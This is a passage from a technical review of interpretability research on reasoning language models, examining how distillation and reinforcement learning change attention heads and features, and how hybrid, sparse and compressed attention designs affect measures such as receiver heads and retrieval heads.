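Zeroing a head's output is also a severe intervention. If a head writes 5.0 for one kind of text and 5.2 for another, only the difference carries information about the text, but zeroing also removes the constant part, which later layers have adapted to. Mean ablation keeps the constant part by replacing the output with its average. In a pilot test on AMC, mean ablation of five new heads lowered the distilled 1.5B model's accuracy from about 60 to about 50 per cent, and mean ablation of five of the starting model's heads did the same. Park and colleagues concluded that mean ablation separated the groups poorly, so they chose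 zero ablation. The result could equally mean that the groups hardly differ in importance.

The largest reported effect among newly active heads came from switching off a few that appeared during supervised training, which cut accuracy on MATH from 56.0 per cent to almost zero. But the results table labels the model tested as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the starting model. If the label is correct, that model already depended on these heads, so supervised training did not bring them into use.

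Changing the strength of the heads from the GRPO circuit for GSM8K was no more informative. Halving their output and increasing it by 30 per cent both lowered the starting model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent. Both changes also raised its MATH score, to 63.0 and 60.2 per cent respectively.

By this scoring method, supervised training quickly made lasting changes to the Qwen model's circuit, while GRPO changed it less. The distilled 1.5B model did worse on all four tests without its new heads, so they probably contribute something, but the comparisons do not show that they specialise in reasoning.

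### How the opening phrase could shape the circuits

Even the comparison of circuits has a weakness, because the clean and corrupted texts differed in their opening phrases. For the starting model, Park and colleagues began the clean text with one of that model's typical openings, such as "We'll use Python to help us", and the corrupted text in the style of the reasoning model. For the reasoning model, they swapped the roles, beginning the clean text with a phrase such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and the corrupted text in the style of the starting model.

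The edge scores therefore show which connections carry the difference between two openings. A head that distinguishes a chatty style from a formal one could score highly without helping to solve the problem. Swapping the texts also changes which prediction counts as clean, so the same model could give two different circuits.

Style could also explain the contrast between supervised training and GRPO. Fine-tuning on traces that begin with "Okay" should teach a model this opening early, and the heads that respond to it would stay in the circuit. If openings vary more under GRPO, heads would enter and leave the circuit. A fairer test would use the same pair of texts for every model, with identical openings but a difference in the problem, such as a changed number.

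Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the opening of a base model's response can greatly affect its accuracy. They fixed the first two tokens and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public, the best opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent.

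Longer responses do not fully explain the gain. The chosen opening increased Olmo's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to responses twice that length and lower accuracy than using no fixed opening. The chosen opening also gave better results when Wang and colleagues cut off all responses at the same length.

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's best opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When Wang and colleagues ran the base and trained models on identical text, the predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards. The base model also reached the trained model's accuracy when it continued from an opening that the trained model had written. Park and colleagues built their circuits around the start of the response, which may be the part that reinforcement learning changes most.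 Their findings could still reflect a real effect of training, but that effect would concern how a response begins more than how the model works through a problem.

### What a student shares with its teacher

Park and colleagues compared trained models with their starting points, whereas Hartman and colleagues tested whether a student attends to the same sentences as its teacher. Hartman and colleagues had already ranked the sentences in 128 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, once using that model's receiver heads and once using those of Llama-3.2-3B. They then trained the Llama model on the Qwen model's traces, selected its receiver heads again and compared the two models' rankings again.

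| Problems | Rank correlation, before and after | Overlap of top five sentences, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.41 |
| MMLU | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.23, 0.31 |

The overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two top-five lists. On both tests, the increase means that the lists share about half a sentence more per trace.

Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors, but agreement was high before distillation, which limits how much the student could have inherited. The Llama model agreed with the teacher at 0.70 on MATH before it trained on any of the teacher's traces, so most of the final 0.78 cannot come from distillation. As with the original rankings, sentence position and the wording of the shared text could explain much of the agreement.

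The rise of 0.08 could be an effect of distillation, but the experiment has no comparison student trained on other data. Training on any long reasoning traces might make the Llama model attend more like other reasoning models. To test this, Hartman and colleagues could train a second copy on traces from an unrelated teacher and compare it with the same Qwen model. If that copy also reached 0.78, the increase would not depend on which teacher produced the traces. A third copy, trained on ordinary worked solutions, would show whether long traces were necessary. Repeating the training would also help, because the student's ranking uses only six receiver heads, and a change in one or two could shift the result.

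In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied student models trained to match a teacher's output probabilities. Their main teacher was GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and its student was DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million. Both models had to continue number sequences embedded in short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The researchers switched off attention heads and feed-forward parts and kept those whose removal reduced the models' preference for the right number by at least 20 per cent.

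On average, the teacher's raw score for the right number was 6.12 higher than its score for the last number in the sequence, which makes the right number about 450 times as probable. The student's average difference was 3.75, which makes the right number about 43 times as probable. Removing each model's circuit reduced the difference to slightly below zero, so the circuits were necessary for the task.

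The student did not reproduce the teacher's circuit. For example, an early head in the teacher attends to previous mentions of similar items, but Haskins and Adams found no equivalent in the student. The student also combined in one component other functions that the teacher spread over several, and it relied more heavily on fewer components. Haskins and Adams found similar changes when they compared BERT with DistilBERT and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 4-billion-parameter student.

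DistilGPT2 did not copy its teacher's mechanism, even though it was trained on the teacher's output probabilities, which contain more information than written text. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a student trained only on text inherits its teacher's mechanism. However, DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as its teacher, so it had to drop or combine something. An R1 distilled model keeps the size and pretrained parameters of its own base model. It could gain heads relative to that base model, as Park and colleagues report, and still work quite differently from R1.

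### Features that appear after distillation

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared features of base and distilled models instead of heads. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's residual stream. If a feature's direction has length a in the base model and b in the distilled model, its score is

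$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the distilled model. For example, a length of 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the other gives a score of 0.75.

In the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students, most of the 32,768 features scored around 0.5. The 14B student had the highest average score, which suggests that it had more features of its own. Features scoring near 1 included some for reconsidering a step and for checking a calculation. Strengthening one feature made a distilled model check its answer repeatedly, even when asked "What is 5-1?".

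Baek and Tegmark then switched off features that were often active at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The distilled models' scores for these words fell, while the base models' scores hardly changed. This doesn't establish that the features do something only after distillation, because the test used only features with scores above 0.5. By definition, these features have longer directions in the distilled model, so switching them off removes more from that model. The test words are also cue words, so the features may respond to wording. Crosscoder training adds another bias, because it penalises the length of both directions. A feature that the base model uses weakly may therefore end up with almost no base direction and appear new.

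*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applied the same score to models trained with supervised training or reinforcement learning. Most features were again shared by the trained model and its base, but the small minority specific to one model were distributed very differently under the two methods.

### Reusing what the base model already has

If most features are common to both models, reasoning training may mainly put existing abilities to use. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a dispute over this. In some studies, base models matched reasoning models when both had many attempts at each problem and one correct attempt counted as solving it. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in 64. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the model produce more often the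 correct solutions that the base model produces rarely. Other studies in the survey found that models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides internal evidence that distillation reuses representations already present in the base model. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distilled version on the same traces and derived a backtracking vector from each, using activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the trace changed course. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither had this effect in the base model.

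Distillation therefore seems to have taught the model a new response to something the base model already represented. The base model's vector probably encodes something more abstract than words such as "wait", because it did not directly favour them. The vector only partly explains backtracking, since it was also active in many places without backtracking, and random noise also increased the use of "wait" to some extent. Ward and colleagues studied one distilled model.

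In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason by steering them. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. During the test, the base model generated the response while the reasoning model ran alongside it. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

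The study measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed. Its fairest comparison uses three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives their MATH-500 results.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
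| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all sizes and three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Control tests on two of the reinforcement-learning models support part of this conclusion. Choosing a random category reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

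The result for distilled models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may fail to capture what distillation changed. The distilled models' style may also differ more from the base model's, which would leave more to correct. In the 32B comparison, steering affected about 23 per cent of tokens for the distilled model and 12 per cent for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Their conclusion is still compatible with Ward and colleagues' finding. Distillation may build a new response on a representation the base model already has, and steering the base model cannot supply that response.

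*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites other studies in which training strengthened or reused existing circuits, including one that tracks the entities in a text.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on science questions. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a circuit of 297 attention heads that affected its answers, or 51.6 per cent of all its heads. After supervised training, the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52 per cent of the original ones. After further training with reinforcement learning, it had about 296, including 68 per cent of the original ones.

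Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original circuit. But circuits this large overlap substantially by chance. A random selection of 265 heads would include about 46 per cent of the original ones, and a selection of 296 about 51 per cent. The overlap after supervised training is only slightly better than chance, which could mean that training changed the circuit extensively or that the search is unstable. Running the search twice on the untrained model would help distinguish these explanations. Supervised training also made this circuit smaller, which is a different direction of change from the one Park and colleagues describe.

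An ability that a model has before reasoning training may come from reasoning traces in its pretraining data. Late in pretraining, Olmo-3-7B was trained on data that included synthetic reasoning traces, 83 per cent of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and retrained the model on it from an earlier checkpoint. When they made the model begin its response with "Chicken", it scored 37.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model retrained on the unedited sample. The base model had learned to reason after a particular word because its training data paired that word with reasoning.

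## How a model's architecture shapes its attention patterns

The design of a model's attention layers determines what kind of attention pattern a researcher can record. The R1 distilled models stay close to the original transformer, in which each head in every layer computes a weight for each earlier token, and the weights sum to one. Several major open-weight models released in 2026 depart from this design. The weights still sum to one when heads share keys and values or attend only to a sliding window or selected tokens, though many of the weights may be zero. A learned sink makes the weights sum to less than one, and a layer with a running memory computes no attention weights.

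### Heads that share keys and values

Many models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values instead of each having its own. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, write the output of head h as

$$O_h=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_hK_{g(h)}^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_{g(h)}$$

where g(h) is the group that the head belongs to and d_h is the size of its query vectors. Each head keeps its own queries, so it also keeps its own attention pattern. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one small compressed vector per token for all heads to share. It too gives every head a weight for every token.

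Shared keys could still make a whole group of heads attend to the same tokens, which would inflate any count of specialised heads. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B, where seven heads share each set of keys and values. Groups with at least one retrieval head had an average of 2.1, and only 3.7 per cent of those groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads, so heads in the same group often behave differently.

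Sharing matters more when researchers switch heads off. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with Pythia, an older family without this sharing. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to switch off, one after another, to destroy 80 per cent of a model's performance on three tasks. The first is to end a sentence in which one person gives something to another with the recipient's name. The second is to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the third is to recall facts.

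| Model | Recipient | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that shared keys and values may make large models easier to study. But the ablation counts are not directly comparable because, as Venkatesh explains, switching off one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets, so a single ablation can disable half a layer. Six ablations could affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 that Pythia-1.4B needed on repeated tokens.

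The location of the damage might explain the gap on facts, which this arithmetic cannot. In both Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, where damage may stop the model from processing the words at all. Venkatesh's control, a head from a middle layer, does not rule this out. Such general damage would also explain why the same head ranked first for both easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit. The two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and Venkatesh notes that only matched models trained with and without sharing could isolate its effect.

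The R1 distilled models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 also share keys and values between heads. To test a single receiver head in one of these models, a researcher should zero that head's output and leave the shared values unchanged.

### Windows, selected tokens and compressed blocks

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. A 128-token window would hold just over four sentences of 29 tokens, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' traces. The receiver-head method skips pairs fewer than four sentences apart, so it would have almost nothing to score in such a layer.

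Sparse attention can reach further back, but only to selected places. In DeepSeek's version, a small extra component called an indexer gives each earlier position s a score for the current token t:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has its own queries q and keys k, and w weights each of its heads. The layer keeps the highest-scoring positions, and the ordinary heads compute their softmax over only those. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps up to 2,048 positions. In a trace of 4,208 tokens, the last token's row would then contain at least 2,160 zeros. Some of those zeros fall on tokens that a head would have given little weight anyway, and others on tokens that it might have attended to if the indexer had selected them.

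All heads in a DeepSeek sparse layer attend within the same selection, so the sentences they attend to will overlap to some extent regardless of what each head does. Bogdan and colleagues took such overlap between receiver heads as a sign that some sentences are important, but it would be weaker evidence in this kind of model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes layers that reuse an earlier layer's selection, which also causes overlap across layers.

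The previous generation, from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens before any head attends to them. It has two kinds of compressed layer. One merges tokens four to one and then selects among the merged entries, according to Hugging Face's explainer *DeepSeek-V4*. The other merges 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. *LeanSparse* (2026) reports that the two kinds alternate in the smaller model, V4-Flash. Both kinds also attend to a window of recent, uncompressed tokens.

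For the 4,208-token trace, the lighter compression leaves 1,052 entries. An average sentence spans about seven of them, so a researcher could estimate how much attention it receives. The estimate would be somewhat blurred at the sentence's edges because each entry draws on eight tokens and overlaps with its neighbour. The heavier compression leaves only 32 complete entries, each covering more than four sentences, so a head's attention weights cannot show which sentence within an entry mattered.

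An entry's weight can be divided among its tokens only approximately. The layer computes each token's contribution separately for each number in the entry's vector, so one token may supply most of the first number and almost none of the second.

### Learned sinks and output gates

Ordinary heads place their spare attention on a sink because their weights must sum to one. *DeepSeek-V4* removes that constraint with a learned sink, an extra term z′ in the denominator that belongs to no token:

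$$a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}+e^{z'}}$$

The scores 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example gave ordinary weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If z′ is 2, the denominator rises from 11.11 to 18.50 and the weights fall to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, which total 0.60. If z′ is 6, the weights total less than 0.03, so the head is almost switched off.

A row's total now shows how much the head is drawing on the text. Averaging raw weights gives a nearly idle row little influence, which is probably what a researcher wants. But measures that rescale each row to sum to one, such as the attention centroid, count an idle row as much as an active one.

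An output gate has a similar effect but doesn't appear in the attention pattern. The head's attention weights still sum to one, but the layer then multiplies the head's output by numbers it calculates from the current token. If a token has a weight of 0.67 and the gate is 0.01, the token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models both gate their full-attention layers. Raw attention weights are therefore less reliable in these models than in the R1 distilled models, and a contribution weight has to include the gate.

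### Layers with a running memory

Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with linear-attention layers, or linear layers for short. Instead of keeping every token's key and value, a linear layer maintains a memory S of fixed size. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, give the general form (they are not the group that measured attention to single tokens):

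$$S_t=M_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{T},\qquad o_t=q_t^{T}S_t$$

At each token, the layer fades or edits the old memory through M_t, adds the new key and value, and uses the query to produce its output o_t. There is no softmax and no row of weights. Substituting the first equation into itself, however, gives

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\left(q_t^{T}M_tM_{t-1}\cdots M_{i+1}k_i\right)v_i^{T}$$

The part in brackets is a single number, the implied weight of token i on token t. If M multiplies the memory by 0.9 at each step and the query and key have a dot product of 1, a token 10 places back has an implied weight of 0.35, and one 50 places back has 0.005.

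Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative, need not sum to one, and depend on the tokens in between. In Gated DeltaNet, the type of linear layer in Qwen3.5, adding an item also removes some of what the memory held under a similar key. If a trace states 419,430 twice, the second statement may partly overwrite the first.

In a hybrid model with 48 layers, one in four of which uses full attention, a researcher can compute receiver scores directly in only 12 layers. With 40 heads per layer, as in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, that is 480 heads instead of 1,920. Choosing the top 16 would then be less strict, because it would select 3.3 per cent of the available heads instead of 0.8 per cent.

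Much of the attention behavior that receiver scores are meant to detect may still occur in those 12 layers. Li, Yang and their co-authors converted two 3-billion-parameter models into hybrids with different numbers of full-attention layers. Performance on tests of finding information in long texts rose steadily with the number of full-attention layers. Accuracy on short common-sense questions hardly changed, and a single full-attention layer was nearly enough to match the original model.

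Tan and colleagues built an experimental hybrid that divides full and linear attention between the heads within a layer, rather than between layers. They gave full attention to the heads that mattered most for retrieval, so anyone looking for receiver heads in their model would start with a group already selected for a related function.

### Attention designs in late 2026

The table compares R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with newer open-weight models. The layer counts for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Raschka gives the counts for K3.1 Pro and outlines the GLM and Muse designs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the counts for Qwen3.5.

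| Model | Attention design | Layers with attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Full attention with shared keys and values | 48 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Three Gated DeltaNet layers, then one gated full-attention layer | 16 of 64 |
| Kimi K3 | Linear layers, with gated MLA in the rest | 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Linear layers, with gated sparse attention in the rest | 24 of 93, over selected tokens |
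| GLM-5.3-Flash | Linear layers mixed with MLA and sparse attention | Only the non-linear layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Light and heavy compression in alternation, plus a window; learned sinks | All, mostly over merged entries |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Window only in two layers; window plus sparse attention to shared entries in 38 | 40 of 40, over recent tokens and selected entries |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gated local and global attention with shared keys and values | All |

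A model with few attention layers can still have many heads. Kimi K3 has 96 heads per layer, so its 24 full-attention layers contain 2,304 heads, more than all of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These layers are spread through the network, at every fourth layer and the last, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The model's size is a greater obstacle to studying its attention, because most research groups cannot run detailed experiments on 2.8 trillion parameters.

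### Linear layers build the query

Zeng and colleagues tested what the linear layers contribute in hybrid models, where full-attention layers may do most of the long-distance retrieval. They gave Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The models had to answer without a reasoning trace.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers cut the network off after each layer in turn. Retrieval stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, a full-attention layer that they call the reader. When they set the outputs of the three linear layers just before it to zero, the reader's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later full-attention layers recovered the answer.

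Zeng and colleagues used a transplant to show more clearly what the three layers do. They ran two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the layers' output at the final token from one run into the other. In 99 per cent of prompt pairs, the model answered the other prompt's question, and the reader's attention moved to the pair in the list which that question asked about. Copying the layers' memory instead, and letting the model process its own final token, worked equally well. Transplanting the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect.

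The reader finds a pair by matching its query against the keys, so the three linear layers could have affected the query or the keys. To test each separately, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with queries from a run without those layers and keys from a normal run. The correct pair ranked first in only about half the prompts. It ranked first in every prompt when the queries came from the normal run and the keys from the run without the layers. The linear layers therefore mainly set the query, which the full-attention layer uses to look up the answer.

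This division of work may be common to hybrid models. The researchers replaced the equivalent layers in Granite4.0-7B with those from Qwen3.5-9B, adding only linear maps between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with zero when they removed Granite's layers without replacing them. The reverse swap raised accuracy only from 35 to 46 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the intact model. In Qwen3.5-27B, transplanting any single group of linear layers failed to redirect the answer, but transplanting several together redirected it in 98 per cent of cases.

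A lookup in an eight-item list is far simpler than one in a long reasoning trace, where the model has to work out for itself what to look for. Still, the experiment shows that attention patterns in a hybrid model can leave out part of a lookup. If a head attends to an early plan, its pattern shows where the lookup ended, but the computation that directed it there may be in linear layers, which have no attention pattern.

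### Sinks in hybrid models

Attention sinks persist in hybrids, though in a different form. In ordinary transformers, they occur alongside massive activations, a few entries in a token's residual stream that are thousands of times larger than usual and stay large through most of the middle layers. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked these entries through hybrids with five types of linear layer.

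In models with one full-attention layer in twelve, the large entries appeared as spikes. The sink token's peak within a run of linear layers came just before the next full-attention layer in at least 99.4 per cent of cases. One spike the researchers traced in detail began in layer 11. In layer 12, a full-attention layer, later tokens attended heavily to the token with the spike, and an update of the opposite sign then largely cancelled it. In a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, the activation between spikes averaged 18 per cent of the lower neighbouring spike. With one full-attention layer in three, it averaged 78 per cent, much closer to an ordinary transformer. Su and colleagues found the same general pattern in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5.

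When Su and colleagues trained small hybrid models with gates on the full-attention layers, the spikes became much smaller but stayed in the same positions. By contrast, earlier work had reported that output gates could eliminate both massive activations and attention sinks in ordinary transformers.

The spikes also affect performance. In six small hybrids, the researchers set the four largest entries of the first token to zero before each full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Retrieval declined most. Accuracy on one test of finding a hidden item fell from 36.9 to 4.3 per cent, while a test of physical common sense lost only about three points. Zeroing four random entries had almost no effect in the two models where the researchers tried it. The losses remained large when the researchers held each layer's input scaling fixed, so they weren't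 caused only by rescaling, which enlarges the other entries when a huge one is removed.

An attention sink can be essential to a model even if the sink holds no information about the problem, possibly because heads would otherwise place their spare attention on ordinary tokens and mix irrelevant information into the residual stream.

A high receiver score may reflect a sink rather than an important step, because sinks can be identified with a similar calculation. In hybrids, the token with the largest activation often differs between layers, so Su and colleagues instead identified the sink as the token with the highest average attention from all later tokens, over all heads and full-attention layers. A sentence's vertical attention score is calculated in nearly the same way, except that it uses sentences, treats each head separately and skips nearby text. A researcher therefore has to check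 what the attended tokens contribute to tell a sink from an important step.

### Position encoding and retrieval heads

Most current models tell attention heads where tokens are by rotary position embedding (RoPE). It treats a query or key as a series of pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. A head's score for two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. Pair i turns by

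$$\theta^{-2i/d}$$

radians per token, where d is the length of the vector and θ is a constant called the base. With 128 numbers, the first pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens. The last takes about 54,000 tokens if the base is 10,000, and about 5 million if it is 1,000,000. Developers raise the base so that models can handle longer texts.

Bayram tested whether a higher base prevents retrieval heads from forming by hiding a random passphrase in a long text from old books and counting the heads that attended most to the passphrase when the model was about to repeat it.

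| Model | Base | Shared keys and values | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | No | 42 of 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | Yes | 47 of 1,024 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | No | 87 of 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | Yes | 59 of 784 |

Models with a higher base did not consistently have fewer retrieval heads. Two models with the same base had counts that differed by nearly a factor of two, and sharing keys and values did not consistently change the count. The models also differ in their training data and tokenizers, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause. The count can also change within a single model during training. Across OLMo-2's pretraining checkpoints, it stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449, a far larger change than any difference in the table.

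Causal tests give stronger evidence. Switching off OLMo-2's 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same test with 58 heads reduced accuracy to 58 per cent. Bayram then set 32 of the 128 numbers in each query and key vector to zero in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads. Accuracy fell to 17.5 per cent when these were the slowest-rotating numbers, but was 98 per cent when they were chosen at random. Long-distance retrieval therefore depends on the slowly rotating part of the vectors, which changes little between nearby positions.

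The choice of detection method affects which heads a study finds. When Bayram identified Qwen's retrieval heads with a stricter copying test, only 22 per cent of the heads on either list appeared on both. The conclusion about slow rotation held for both lists, but a claim about a particular head might not have.

Kimi K3 has no position encoding, so researchers cannot repeat a study of fast and slow rotation on it. Its linear layers process tokens in order and could supply information about position instead. The bias towards recent sentences that complicates receiver scores may therefore differ in Kimi K3, and researchers should measure it there before correcting for it.

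### Adapting the measures to hybrids

Methods that analyze the text work unchanged on hybrid models. Resampling and AttriCoT need only the model's output or its token probabilities, so they capture influence through both linear and full-attention layers. The option-entropy scores that separate steadfast from wavering heads use each head's output, and researchers can read the outputs of linear layers in the same way.

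Receiver heads, reasoning-focus heads and the attention centroid all require a table of weights. The simplest adaptation is to compute them only in the full-attention layers and report how many layers that leaves out. Implied weights could extend them to the linear layers, but the formulas would need changes because implied weights can be negative. A strongly negative weight counts as a peak in kurtosis, because the fourth power removes its sign, and positive and negative weights can cancel when averaged over a sentence. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent this, and the centroid would need the same step because an average position makes little sense with negative weights.

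Compression affects these measures differently. The centroid would remain usable even under the heaviest compression in DeepSeek-V4, because a block of 128 tokens is only 3 per cent of a 4,208-token trace. The same compression would make FAI unusable, because FAI scores single tokens by the attention they receive from later text. WAAD counts no distance above ten tokens, so the uncompressed window probably contains most of the data needed to calculate it.

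Attention suppression needs the most care. If a researcher blocks attention to a sentence in the 12 full-attention layers of a 48-layer hybrid, the 36 linear layers can still carry its content forward, so the test would underestimate the sentence's influence. The researcher could save each linear layer's memory just before the sentence and restore it just after, which would remove the sentence from the memory that later tokens use. Zeng and colleagues have shown that copying memories between runs is practical. The restored memory would also lack the fading and overwriting that the sentence would have caused, which slightly changes the model's normal conditions.

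Researchers have fewer established methods for interpreting linear layers than for interpreting attention heads. Zeng and colleagues remove layers and transplant their outputs or memories. They also cite studies that located factual recall in Mamba, a model without attention layers, and found that several methods developed for transformers also worked on recurrent models. Probes and sparse autoencoders should transfer too, since they use activations rather than attention weights. But in some new models, researchers would first have to decide which activations to use. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones that mix between layers, and a feature could be spread across them.

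## What counts as the same finding in another model

An adapted measure lets researchers repeat a study on a new model, but they still need to decide what would count as the same result. If head 6 in layer 36 of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a receiver head, its head number doesn't help them find the matching head in another model. A standard transformer layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their parameters leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Training is therefore no more likely to put a particular function in head 6 than in head 20. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that layer numbers do carry meaning, because the layers run in order.

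Anyone making a claim about reasoning models in general needs a definition of "the same head" that does not depend on numbering. A safety auditor who cares about only one model does not need this definition and can repeat the whole analysis on that model.

### Kinds of sameness

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond. They can share a function, a depth in the network, a time of appearance during training, a set of relations to other components, or a region of the space of possible weights. Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement. But a claim that two heads share a function can mean that they have the same attention pattern on some text, do the same job, or are equally important. Each claim needs its own evidence, because heads that match in one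 of these respects can differ in the next.

A head's attention pattern can be misleading about its function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how models use a word such as "marinated" to work out that "lamb" means meat. It studies the Pythia models, whose developers released nine extra training runs at several sizes, each with different random starting parameters (a different "seed"). In the 14-million-parameter version, one head in layer 3 gave the clarifying word an average attention weight of 0.76. Because that word always came immediately before the noun, the head could look as if it resolved ambiguity even if it was responding to word position. When the researchers inserted "kind of" or a similar phrase between the two words, the head attended mainly to the last inserted word.

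Another head in the same layer still attended to the clarifying word, but neither head did so when that word was a verb. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter version attended to it under all these changes. Testing only the original sentences would have suggested that the two models share a mechanism. Receiver heads need similar tests, such as moving a plan to a different place in the trace and checking whether the heads still attend to it.

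Depth is an imprecise criterion for matching heads across models. Across the nine seeds of the smallest Pythia, the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. Requiring the same layer would therefore reject many training runs of the same model. Requiring only that the head be in the middle of the network would accept them, but if a third of the layers count as the middle, a randomly placed head would pass a third of the time.

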